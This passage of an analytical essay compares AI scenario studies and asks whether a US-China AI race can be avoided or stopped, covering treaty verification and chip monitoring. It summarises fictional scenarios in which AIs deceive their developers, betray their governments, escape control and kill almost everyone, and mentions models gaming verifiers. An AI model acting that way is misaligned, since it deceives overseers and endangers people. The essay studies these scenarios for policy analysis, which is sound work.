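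Only some of these rules remove contradictory futures. The staff also dropped futures with neither automated research nor a solution to alignment, which are possible, because they thought alignment mattered less if AI never became very capable. By this stage, none of the remaining futures of this kind included a state race, so removing them raised the share with a race from 33 to 40 percent, though the rule had nothing to do with how governments behave.

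The front-runner rule is harder to justify. If an American developer is a year ahead of everyone, the American lead over China can't be less than a year. But if the front-runner is Chinese, there is no contradiction, because the US being behind also counts as an American lead of less than a year. The rule therefore discards every future in which a Chinese developer leads the world by a year and there is no treaty. In explaining the rule, the Centre also describes the narrow American lead as at least a year, although it defines it as less than a year.

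The rule about downloadable models also has a mistake. The Centre says it left out futures where such models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because misuse is more relevant to policy. But the pair it lists for removal is downloadable models without adequate safeguards, where misuse is most likely. This doesn't change the count, because either version removes a quarter of the remaining combinations.

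### Why the count is not a probability

The 40 percent in the table is the share of combinations that include a race, not the probability of one. The Centre considered giving its scenarios likelihoods and decided against it, and the method does not supply them. Of the 210 combinations, 120, or 57 percent, include the binding international agreement. Treaties are this common only because the front-runner rule removes futures without one. Kyle Chan of Brookings, who considers such a treaty very unlikely, could therefore accept every step of the count without changing his mind.

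To estimate how likely a race is, analysts have to judge how likely each combination in the table is, and different judgments can give very different answers. As a made-up example, suppose there is an 80 percent chance that AI automates research, a 75 percent chance of a state race if it does, and no chance of one otherwise. The probability of a race is then 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent. If the first two chances are instead 30 and 20 percent, it is 6 percent.

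Another reasonable rule would change the count again. In 84 of the 210 combinations, AI can triple the speed of AI research but can't reliably do ordinary office tasks. The Centre could have discarded these combinations as too strange. That would leave 42 with a race and 84 without, bringing the share with a race back to 33 percent.

The rule that ties a state race to automated research has the largest effect. If the staff had applied only their other three rules, the combinations would have split evenly, 126 with a race and 126 without. Futures without a race are in the majority only because of this one claim about how governments behave.

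That claim is open to dispute, because governments can race for something that never arrives. There could have been a race to build the hydrogen bomb even if it had turned out to be impossible. Two governments could likewise spend $10 billion each on AI because they expected automated research, and then never get it. The rule excludes only races in which automated research never arrives. It still allows a race that begins before automated research arrives, because the nine factors have no dates.

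The rule is partly reasonable, because governments would probably lose interest if AI disappointed them for long enough, and a race that fades after two years is less dangerous than one that lasts twenty. But under the Centre's definition, it counts as a race once both governments have launched their projects, even if they later abandon them.

### From 210 combinations to five stories

The staff grouped combinations with similar consequences because 210 scenarios are too many for policymakers to read. For each group, they asked whether changing one factor would change what a government should do.

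In one group, tension between the United States and China turns into conflict. In its typical form, AI automates research, the American lead is narrow, and there is no treaty. Twelve of the 210 combinations fit that description and also include a state race. They differ in whether agents can do office work, whether anyone has solved alignment, and whether downloadable models and good safeguards exist. The staff treated such differences as variations on one story unless they changed the decisions a government faced.

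The grouping produced ten initial narratives, which the staff wrote year by year. Narratives that began the same way shared an opening until some event made them diverge, so the branch points came partly from the grouping. The staff then invited 20 experts from universities, civil society and government to review the drafts, but left out people who worked directly for AI companies.

The reviewers changed the race scenario in particular. The staff had assumed that the competition would lead to acute conflict once governments backed it. Reviewers suggested that the two countries might instead act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff. The Centre kept both versions as alternative endings.

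The five finished scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. The Centre also estimated how quickly the computing power behind the largest model would grow in each scenario. It gave Diplomacy and Arms Race the same starting rate, a factor of 3.25 a year, and Take-off a rate of 3.5. In these estimates, a race between states doesn't produce the fastest AI growth. The staff chose the figures as assumptions to fit the stories, so they show how the Centre thinks about a race but can't confirm that it is right.

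The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* returns to a two-axis grid to present its scenarios. One axis is whether progress is fast or gradual, and the other is whether a single developer dominates or several compete. The grid does less harm at this stage because it only arranges scenarios that came from a richer analysis. But neither axis covers state rivalry, so readers who look only at the grid will miss the factor that matters most to whether there is a race.

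### RAND's eight futures

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), describes eight futures. It draws on assumption-based planning, a method for identifying what has to be true for a plan to work.

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the method, which RAND developed for the US Army. Dewar's later book of the same title divides it into five steps. They are easiest to follow with an example, such as a plan to preserve the American lead in AI by restricting chip sales to China.

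1. Identify the assumptions. The plan assumes, among other things, that AI will keep needing advanced chips, that China can't make enough of its own, and that allies will not sell them.
2. Find the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change without it, and vulnerable if something could plausibly break it. China's inability to make enough chips is probably both.
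3. Choose signposts, events that would show an assumption starting to fail. A leading Chinese model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be one.
4. Take shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true. Washington could persuade allies to restrict sales of chip-making machines as well.
5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for the assumption to fail. Washington could strengthen its cyber defences for a world in which China has equally good AI.

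Dewar illustrates signposts with an outdoor dinner planned on the assumption of warm weather. If that morning's forecast is for evening rain, the host knows to postpone the dinner or move it indoors. The signpost is useful because it comes early enough to act on. A useful signpost for AI would have to appear before a government had committed itself to a race.

RAND's AI report follows the method loosely. Dewar (2009), in *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, describes the method as a way to test and improve existing plans. Pavel and colleagues had no existing plan to test. They imagined eight worlds and discussed the assumptions beneath each. They did not recommend specific policies based on those assumptions, so they largely left out the shaping and hedging steps.

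The eight futures came from a grid with two rows and four columns, with a story in each cell. The rows describe how centralised AGI development is, with either several developers or one clear leader. The columns describe four outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because someone halts its development.

Pavel and colleagues interviewed 26 people who work on AI or geopolitics and used those conversations to shape the grid. Many thought centralisation would matter a great deal. The interviewees also generally disliked the idea that the United States would simply win or lose, which is partly why the grid has four outcomes.

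There is still no separate column for an outcome in which AGI strengthens both the United States and its rivals compared with the rest of the world. Pavel and colleagues considered this outcome within the columns where one side gains more, because they thought such growth would usually favour one side. That choice matters for the race because both sides have less reason to hurry in a future where both do well.

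The grid also differs from the Centre's nine factors in a more basic way. Its columns are outcomes, so the authors had to write a story for each one, likely or not. Shell's planners did something similar when they wrote out their three-miracles scenario to see what it required. Writing such stories is a good way to discover assumptions. In the scenario where a coalition of democracies leads, for example, Pavel and colleagues assume that being ahead in AI brings geopolitical power, which is the prize premise. They then say that it is unclear whether this is true, and that a country might do just as well by following closely behind.

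"Cold War 2" shows what can happen if the premise is wrong. The United States and China each develop AGI as fast as they can and try to deny the other the means to build it. They end up roughly level, and neither gets a decisive advantage. But the rivalry is more dangerous than before because both have put AI into their weapons.

A race is harder to avoid in this set than in the Centre's. The row for several developers is labelled "Multiple actors tightly race to develop AGI", so four of the eight futures include a race by definition. The other row doesn't rule out a race. In "The AGI Coup", companies rush to build AGI and lose control of it. In "The New '90s", the United States gets more than a year ahead and stays there. Development halts in two futures, after a serious accident in "The Corked Bottle" and through Chinese escalation in "Mushroom Cloud Computing", but only once work is well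 under way.

RAND built the set this way to prepare officials for the futures with the largest effects, even unlikely ones, and says that its eight futures do not cover every possibility. It also assumes from the start that AGI is possible and will transform the world. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Mitre and Predd, explains why RAND's wider programme takes this possibility seriously. They think the opposite assumption would leave the United States without ideas if AGI did arrive. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes a similar choice. It sets aside whether and when AGI will arrive and examines how it would affect competition with China.

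This is sensible preparation for AGI, but it makes the eight futures a poor test of whether a race is inevitable, because none of them includes a stall in progress.

### The British scenarios

The British government has produced two sets of AI scenarios for 2030. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, built the first in 2023 using morphological analysis and workshops with more than 70 experts. It published the set in April 2025 as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*.

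The officials used five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries get along. Each had two extremes, giving 32 combinations. The officials compared every extreme with every other and discarded the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. A future could therefore be chosen because it differed from the rest, even if few voters expected it.

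The Government Office for Science's update, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), makes the effect on jobs a separate uncertainty and scores all six uncertainties from 1 to 5, which allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Officials used research and expert judgement to develop five contrasting scenarios from these. They assigned no likelihoods, and left out any new action by the British government so that departments could test their own policies against each scenario.

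At the lowest score on the scale for global cooperation, rivalry over powerful and militarised AI leads to conflict. At the highest, countries agree on shared standards, but "strategic competition and the militarisation of AI persists". No score describes a world where the competition has ended. The officials chose the ends of each scale as plausible extremes for 2030, and four years is a short time for two great powers to stop competing, but the scenarios still leave out what would follow if they did.

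The Government Office for Science describes an arms race in "Take-Off", where AI outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task, China is close behind the United States, and both neglect safety. In "Slow Burn", where progress slows, the two countries keep competing and use trade controls against each other, but the Office doesn't describe an arms race. The Office therefore links an arms race to very rapid progress in its stories, as the Centre does with a formal rule.

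### Which premises do the sets vary?

A set of scenarios can test a premise only if the premise is true in some futures and false in others. The three sets differ considerably in which ones they test:

| Premise | Centre for Future Generations | Pavel and colleagues | Government Office for Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | Treated as a result of superintelligence | Varies | Varies in part, through how long a lead lasts |
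| Rival | Varies | Nearly fixed, with the United States and China competing | Competition fixed, but its intensity varies |
| Control | Varies where AI automates research | Varies | Varies |
| Verification | Not a separate factor | Not a separate factor | Not a separate factor |
| Progress | Varies | Fixed, since AGI is possible | Varies |

The Centre's set is the most useful for asking whether a race is inevitable, because it leaves open the possibility that the premises about a rival and about progress are wrong. RAND's set is better for examining what the winner of a race would gain, since its scenarios range from American dominance to a world in which AGI weakens every government. The British set shows how ordinary competition could continue without an arms race.

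Agreement between the sets is weaker evidence than it may seem, because people who read and advise each other may share the same blind spots. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, reviewed the Centre's drafts. So did Jeff Alstott of RAND, whom Pavel and colleagues thank for supporting their report. The Centre also took some of its upper limits for computing power from *AI 2027*.

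None of the sets treats verification as a separate uncertainty. The Centre asks whether a binding agreement exists, which is a different question from whether anyone could detect a violation. In the repeated games described earlier, cooperation depended on each country being able to tell when the other had started rushing. A set that leaves out verification can include a treaty without explaining why countries would comply with it.

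The Centre could easily have added the missing factor as a tenth statement, that inspectors could detect a serious violation in time. The 210 combinations would then have become 420. If the staff had discarded every future with a treaty that nobody could check, they would have removed 120 and kept 300. The share of futures with a treaty would have fallen from 57 to 40 percent.

The share with a state race would stay at 40 percent, because no rule connects the treaty to the race. In the original count, 48 of the 84 race combinations also include the treaty. Both can occur in one future, since two countries could race first and sign an agreement later. A list of yes-or-no answers can't show the order of events, so the writers have to work that out in the story. They would also have to defend the new rule, because governments signed a treaty without inspections when they banned biological weapons.

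## What would a future look like in which the race never takes hold?

Counting combinations can show that a future without a race is possible, but it takes a story to explain why its governments and companies decide not to hurry. Writers have described several such futures in varying detail.

| Future | Why the race doesn't take hold |
|---|---|
| Plateau | AI stops improving much, so the progress premise fails |
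| Big AI | China falls more than a year behind, so there is no close rival |
| AI as normal technology | Benefits depend on slow adoption, so being first wins no lasting prize |
| Tool AI | Developers build AI that assists people, not AGI that acts alone |
| d/acc | Developers put defence and decentralisation first |

### AI stops improving

In Plateau, one of the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios, AI companies run out of good text to train their models on, so they turn to training by trial and error, with a program called a verifier checking the model's answers. This works well for mathematics and coding, where an answer is clearly right or wrong. Other kinds of work each need their own verifier, and models often learn to pass the check without doing the work. AI agents keep losing track of long tasks. A trade war makes American data centres more expensive, and investors become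 reluctant to pay for bigger ones.

By late 2026 progress has levelled off and talk of an arms race has mostly faded. Policymakers and defence analysts have concluded that AI won't provide a decisive military edge. The United States and China are still rivals and still invest in AI for cyber operations, but they treat AI as one priority among many.

Early in 2027 the leading company bets on one last training run, with five times as much computing power as any public model has had. In one ending, the new agent is only slightly better. AI shares collapse, and people get used to cheap, useful AI with clear limits. In the other ending, the run succeeds, and within months a competitor releases a similar model for anyone to download. A research group removes its safeguards in December 2027, and criminals use it for a wave of cyberattacks. Although progress has resumed, states don't start a race,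 partly because officials dismiss the breakthrough as an isolated success. Their reaction is hard to believe, since governments had been talking about an arms race only two years earlier.

The stall itself is an even weaker part of the Plateau scenario, in which companies keep building larger models into 2026 but get little for their money. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, cites estimates that the computing power used to train AI has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms make it about three times as effective each year.

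So far this has not happened. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. A correction in March lowered some of these values by up to 20 percent, too little to change that conclusion. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, though it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

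Progress had also not begun to flatten on a broader measure, an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many tests. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 points a year since September 2024.

The time horizons are weaker evidence against Plateau than they first appear. Most of METR's tasks involve software and have answers that can be scored automatically, and the Centre expected AI to keep improving at such tasks even in Plateau. A model that succeeds half the time is also far from dependable. But even sceptics agree that agents can now work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan objected in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that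 the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs, but they still accepted the experiment as further evidence of this ability.

Plateau has therefore become less likely, by a wider margin than any other future in the table. AI could still stall later, but by 2028 governments would have spent several more years preparing to win. The Manhattan Project continued after the German threat had faded, and an AI programme might likewise continue after a stall.

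### China falls behind

In Big AI, agents become good enough to transform office work but still need human supervision. Who can build the best ones depends on computing power, and American export controls keep Chinese companies short of it. They run fewer experiments, produce less artificial training data and can't serve all their customers. By early 2027 they are more than a year behind.

Beijing spends heavily on its own chips but stops short of an arms race. According to the Centre, this is because agents are valuable to businesses but don't yet decide wars, and because both governments know their own bureaucracies will be slow to use them.

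The contest between American companies is much fiercer. Three are tied for the lead, two are close behind, and each uses its own agents to speed up its research, which moves 50 percent faster than in 2024. In Big AI, therefore, companies race at first, but states do not.

In one ending, the companies compete less because they have already won. The five largest are rumoured to have divided the market, and they care more about keeping customers than about building more capable models. Europe depends on them so heavily that a threat to withdraw their services could cripple its economy, so readers who want to avoid a race may not want this future either. In the other ending, a European company produces a competitive model, and governments worry more about jobs than about who leads in AI.

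The Centre's explanation for China's restraint is the weakest part of the scenario. A country that is a year behind doesn't automatically give up, and in Roussel and colleagues' Subversion world the country that is behind is the one that races. Beijing stays calm in Big AI because agents are not decisive in war, so the scenario leaves out the military advantage that countries would race for, as well as a close rival. If Chinese leaders came to believe that the next generation of agents could disable their nuclear forces, being a year behind would frighten them into going faster.

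The gap has also not opened as the Centre described. In late 2026 American companies were ahead by months rather than by more than a year, and Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May that hostile states could match the best models within months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that Chinese developers were adapting new models to domestic chips and had already trained some models on those chips. It argues that cutting off American chips only speeds up this work.

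Still, the Big AI scenario has lost less plausibility than Plateau. The United States has most of the world's computing power for AI, so it could yet gain a lead of more than a year if the next advances depend mainly on huge numbers of advanced chips.

### Being first wins little

The Plateau and Big AI scenarios both depend on something going wrong for somebody. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a future in which AI keeps improving, China keeps up, and there is still little reason to race. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over several decades.

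"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations change their habits, rules and staff to make good use of them. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, and a more capable model removes only some of those limits.

Electric power shows how slow the last stage can be. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric one. The large gains came when they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Generative AI has spread quickly by some measures. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using it, but that use made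 up between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In real hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect an infection. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt such tools slowly.

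If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a country gains little by being first. Suppose a new kind of AI takes twenty years to spread through an economy. A country that gets it six months early would gain far less than one that spreads it five years faster. There may also be no clear moment of victory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue, in a summary published by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), that AGI is not a clear threshold that anyone could act on. Even CNAS, which expects the pursuit of AGI to shape US-China relations, accepts that AGI's arrival might be neither sudden nor observable.

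The evidence against Plateau weakens this scenario much less. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep rising fast, so neither a disappointing model nor an impressive one should change anyone's mind about their thesis. They expect the same even from AI that improves itself, because a better design would not remove obstacles outside the AI system. They had also thought that self-improvement was far off. That assumption looks less safe now, since Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models were leading 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings.

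Because the theory is consistent with both good and bad models, it has to be tested another way. Rapid economic change would refute it. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan noted that American growth was ordinary and unemployment was below 5 percent, as their theory predicts. But the figures would probably be much the same in the early stages of a fast transformation, so they support the theory only mildly.

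The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects advanced AI to spread quickly. Its reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six of that paper's claims, beginning with the claim that adoption will be slow. It also rejects the claim that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right goals. The most important disagreement for the question of a race is whether AI could get around the obstacles that slowed the adoption of electricity. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to make good use of electricity, but a sufficiently capable AI might do much of the reorganising itself.

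Military use of AI is the biggest obstacle to this future. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that military AI follows different rules and that arms races may happen in particular sectors. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, explains why armies adopt AI faster than companies do. A slight advantage in speed or precision can matter a great deal in battle, taxpayers and civilians bear much of the losses from failure, and secrecy hides mistakes that customers or courts would expose in business. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Its AI strategy describes adoption as a race in which "speed wins" and puts funding at risk for military exercises that use too little AI.

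A race to use existing AI could happen without a race to build superintelligence. Cyberattacks are a harder objection to dismiss because, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before doing harm. If the same AI helps attackers much more than defenders, a country could gain a real advantage from being a few months ahead, however slowly its hospitals and factories adopt it.

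This future also needs leaders to believe that winning the race would gain them little. China's policy is closer to that view than America's. The Wire China reports that most of Beijing's influential advisers don't think AGI is imminent, that the leadership has not made it a national priority, and that policy concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. In Washington, even people who want the same emphasis often talk about winning. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) describes two analysts who urged the United States to concentrate on practical uses to win the AI race with China. A race to adopt AI would probably be safer than a race to build superintelligence, because businesses and hospitals want systems they can rely on.

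The normal technology view has therefore been most accurate about the economy and least accurate about war. It has also had little effect on what American leaders believe. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a recommendation as a prediction, but the American government has not followed it.

### Building a different kind of AI

The futures described so far depend mainly on how capable AI turns out to be. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes hopeful visions of technology, asked what would happen if people aimed for something other than AGI. In August 2025 it published two scenarios, titled AI Pathways. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them after interviewing experts, including the economist Anton Korinek and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Both scenarios run to 2035, and the institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents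 them as starting points for criticism, not as predictions or endorsements.

In the Tool AI pathway, developers build powerful systems that help people but have little ability to act on their own. Supporters hope these tools could provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay that argues against building AGI, explains what makes AI a tool. The least troubling systems lack at least one of autonomy, generality and very high capability. For example, a program that bids in auctions acts on its own but can do nothing else, and a small language model can discuss almost anything but isn't very capable. An extremely capable system can still be a tool if it is narrow and easy to control.

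Tool AI would remove much of the danger of a race, but wouldn't by itself remove the reason for one. A government that uses only tools has to believe that a rival with autonomous AI could not overpower it. *Keep The Future Human* says that giving up AGI would make a country safer, not weaker. That seems right if AGI is likely to escape its owner's control, and wrong if a rival could build AGI and control it. In the second case, countries would need an agreement to use only Tool AI. Compliance would be hard to check because the difference between a tool and an agent is largely in the software, which nobody can see from outside a data centre.

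Companies are moving away from tool AI and towards agents. Google launched an app for running teams of agents in the same week that it advertised its operating system, and OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' websites by the autumn of 2026. Tool AI has therefore become a less accurate description of the industry's direction, but it is still a choice, and accidents caused by agents could make it more popular. That choice would become much harder once businesses had reorganised their work around agents.

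D/acc stands for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. In this pathway, many groups develop technology from the bottom up to help people coordinate and to make society harder to attack. In the earlier example of two countries deciding whether to race, a smaller prize was enough to make holding back the best choice for both. Better vaccines, safer software and stronger power grids could reduce what a country gains by attacking first. Countries would not need a treaty, because each benefits from its own defences whatever its rival does.

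However, decentralisation can also work against defence. An AI that finds flaws in software can help a company fix them or help a criminal exploit them, and anyone with a copy can use it for either purpose. In Plateau's second ending, criminals use a model that a company had released openly in good faith. For d/acc to work, defences have to spread at least as fast as the means of attack.

Governments have done little to bring about the d/acc future. Kapoor and Narayanan favour a similar policy, which they call resilience, and want many separate defences across society instead of a single effort to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. In May 2026 they complained that governments were reluctant to pay for it. They think this is partly because restricting a few AI companies is easier to justify than changing how the rest of society protects itself. Nobody with a large budget has seriously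 tried the d/acc approach, so it remains untested.

### Could the contest have failed to start?

All these futures begin in or after 2025, when American officials were already talking about a race. Even if each has become harder to reach, people might have been able to avoid the race earlier. The fairest way to find out is to change one past decision, as with the hydrogen bomb, and ask what would have followed.

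OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly as a counterweight to Google, because they didn't want one company to control advanced AI. If they had decided against it, Google's researchers would probably still have invented the transformer, but nobody would have released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google might have waited longer to release its own chatbots, and officials in Washington would not have seen the event that made many of them take AGI seriously. Anthropic might not exist either, since its founders came from OpenAI.

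Removing OpenAI from history may require more changes than it seems. Its founders were worried about Google and could attract money and talent. If they had not started OpenAI, they would probably have backed another laboratory, unless they had stopped worrying. Elster's objection to the early petrol engine applies here too, because whatever could have produced one rival to Google could have produced another. The transformer's design was also public, so Meta or a Chinese company could have built on it. Without OpenAI, the contest between companies would probably have started later, perhaps by a few years, and safety researchers could have used that time. The rivalry between governments would have changed less, because China's national AI plan came five years before ChatGPT.

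The United States had an alternative to the chip controls it imposed on China in October 2022. The original aim of limiting access to computing power was to prevent misuse by anyone, not to hold back China. According to The Cairo Review, the United States instead targeted China, acting alone and drawing in Japan and the Netherlands against their wishes, and both countries still object to parts of the policy.

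Without those controls, Beijing would have had less reason to build its own chip industry and less evidence that Washington meant to hold it back. But Chinese laboratories would also have had more computing power and might have caught up with American ones, making a race more tempting for both countries. The result would have depended on what China's leaders wanted. If they mainly wanted AI in factories and hospitals, as The Wire China suggests, a milder policy in 2022 might have left the two governments with an ordinary trade rivalry. If they secretly wanted to reach AGI first, the same policy would have given them the chips to try.

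## How do scenarios bring a race that has begun to a stop?

Once a race is under way, each government will want to know that the other has stopped before it stops itself, even if neither still wants to win. The verification premise, that nobody could check an agreement to hold back, is therefore the main obstacle for writers who start with a race and try to end it. Some writers have the two governments negotiate a way around it, while others have an accident frighten everyone into stopping.

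### The two endings of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as its first major release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four co-authors. They worked forward a few months at a time, asking what would probably happen next, and when they reached an ending they threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the disastrous ending first, then added a hopeful one to show how things might go better from nearly the same starting point.

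In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates most of its research during 2027. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is a few months behind and has a stolen copy of one of OpenBrain's earlier models. That autumn, OpenBrain's safety researchers find evidence that its newest AI, Agent-4, is deceiving them and plans to build a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. Their warning leaks to the press. The story branches in October, when a committee of executives and government officials decides whether to keep using Agent-4.

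In the race ending, the committee fears losing to China and settles for quick fixes. Agent-4 builds its successor, which wins the American government's trust. The American and Chinese AIs later end the race by negotiating a peace treaty that no human is able to check. They design a new AI to enforce it, but the new AI serves those AIs rather than people. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

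In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, and researchers confirm its deception and shut the model down. OpenBrain goes back to older models and builds new ones that reason in readable English, so that people can follow their reasoning. This takes time, and DeepCent is close behind. To protect the American lead, the president forces the other leading American companies to give most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from about 20 to 50 percent.

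OpenBrain slows down for a few months while the United States keeps racing. By the middle of 2028, both countries have superintelligence. Their AIs negotiate a treaty, and China's AI, which doesn't share its makers' goals, secretly betrays the Chinese government in return for resources. Chinese leaders sign without understanding what they have agreed to, and the rivalry ends because the United States wins.

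Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that they don't endorse many of the actions in this ending and that it relies on optimistic assumptions about how easily people could align AI. They call it a guess at how humanity might muddle through, not a plan. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi compares the ending to a "hail mary pass" and notes that critics of *AI 2027* wanted a practical path forward, which neither ending gave them.

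### An offer to China

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, tries to lay out that path as a recommendation in the form of a story. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not act, but they delay it until 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he and his colleagues chose a story because many ambitious plans prove unworkable once someone works through what they would require.

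Scott Alexander, a contributor to both scenarios, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that in the story the United States makes only good decisions, while every other country pursues its own interests and cheats when it benefits from doing so. The story is therefore an argument that China would have good reasons to accept if American leaders made the right offer. It is not evidence about what those leaders will do.

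The offer follows a series of frightening incidents in the late 2020s. American leaders want to slow down, but their analysts warn that China would carry on and gain a dangerous advantage. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and the new president proposes that the two countries regulate AI jointly. China agrees partly because it also fears losing control and upsetting society, and partly because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie.

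China would also get equality without the gamble that the trailing country takes in Roussel and colleagues' Subversion world. But the United States would give up whatever China gained. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo responds, much as Katzke and Futerman do, that an American victory would endanger Americans themselves. He adds that nuclear weapons, unlike superintelligence, are very unlikely to turn on their owners or to help a president become a dictator.

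Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He says Chinese laboratories make much of their progress by following American ones, so slowing the United States would slow China too. Arbel and Tokson's point about leaking knowledge supports him, though in the earlier example of a one-year American pause, the leader still lost its lead.

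### What the agreement limits

Plan A allows some AI development rather than halting it for ten years. From the early 2030s, existing companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek train new models inside monitored data centres, under a ceiling on the models' capabilities. Both countries raise the ceiling together and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. They then use enormous numbers of these AIs to work out how to build superintelligence safely.

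Companies also have to publish how they train their models, though conversations with customers stay private. Outsiders can then spot dangerous methods, and a company can't secretly make its AI loyal only to its owners. Publication also helps other companies and countries catch up, which Kokotajlo wants because he doesn't think a few executives or one president should control the only advanced AI.

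The two countries could still race to grow their economies faster. Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150 percent a year and a Chinese one that grows by 100 percent. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would have risen by a factor of (2.5/2)¹⁰, or about 9, and the United States could overpower China. Countries therefore cap and trade computing power so that their economies double at most once a year, and they keep the fastest-growing industries in zones that inspectors from all sides can visit.

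Growth on this scale would be extraordinary, and many economists would reject the forecast. The plan doesn't depend on the forecast being right, since an agreement would be easier to keep if AI changed the economy slowly. But in the story, Plan A is popular with American voters because of its payments to citizens, and those payments depend on very rapid growth.

The authors also have reasons not to go more slowly. Arms agreements often fail. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran little more than two years after it took effect. A long delay would also give a hidden project time to succeed. As chips and methods improve, people may eventually be able to train dangerous AI on a few machines that no inspector could find.

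### How each country checks the other

Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement is meant to be safe to sign even with a rival that cheats as much as it can. It is based on chips, because training advanced AI takes large numbers of them and few companies can make them. The two governments proceed in three steps.

1. They take joint control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design them, and only a few factories make them. Auditors in the factories check that chips go only to licensed buyers.
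2. They find the existing chips. Most are in data centres too large and power-hungry to hide, and sales records help trace the rest. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, which the authors call "whitesites". Each country sends auditors to the other's sites, where monitoring equipment shows what the chips are doing.

The monitoring equipment does not exist yet, and Alexander says it would take one or two years to get ready. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre, so cost is unlikely to prevent an agreement.

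Time might be the obstacle. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, so he gives about even odds that this happens before a president who takes office in January 2029 can propose anything. Governments would have to start developing the equipment well before they knew whether they would use it.

Inspectors also have to interpret what they find. If a factory's records are short by 2,000 chips, someone has to decide whether a clerk made a mistake or a secret project has begun. Officials who want the agreement to survive will be tempted to blame the clerk, while officials who never liked it will suspect the secret project.

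### What a secret project could achieve

The authors expect cheating. In one branch, China builds a secret AI project under a hydroelectric dam. They think such a project would have less than a 10 percent chance of winning, because it would have to both stay hidden and advance fast enough to matter. Alexander says they expect it to take more than a decade to produce an AI that could give China a decisive strategic advantage.

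By a rough calculation, a country that hides 1.5 percent of its chips would need about 67 years to do the computing it could previously do in one year with all of them. But better methods get more out of the same chips. If methods improve threefold each year, the rate the Centre for Future Generations cites, the hidden chips could match the country's entire original stock in just under four years. If they improve by a factor of 1.5 each year, it would take a little over ten.

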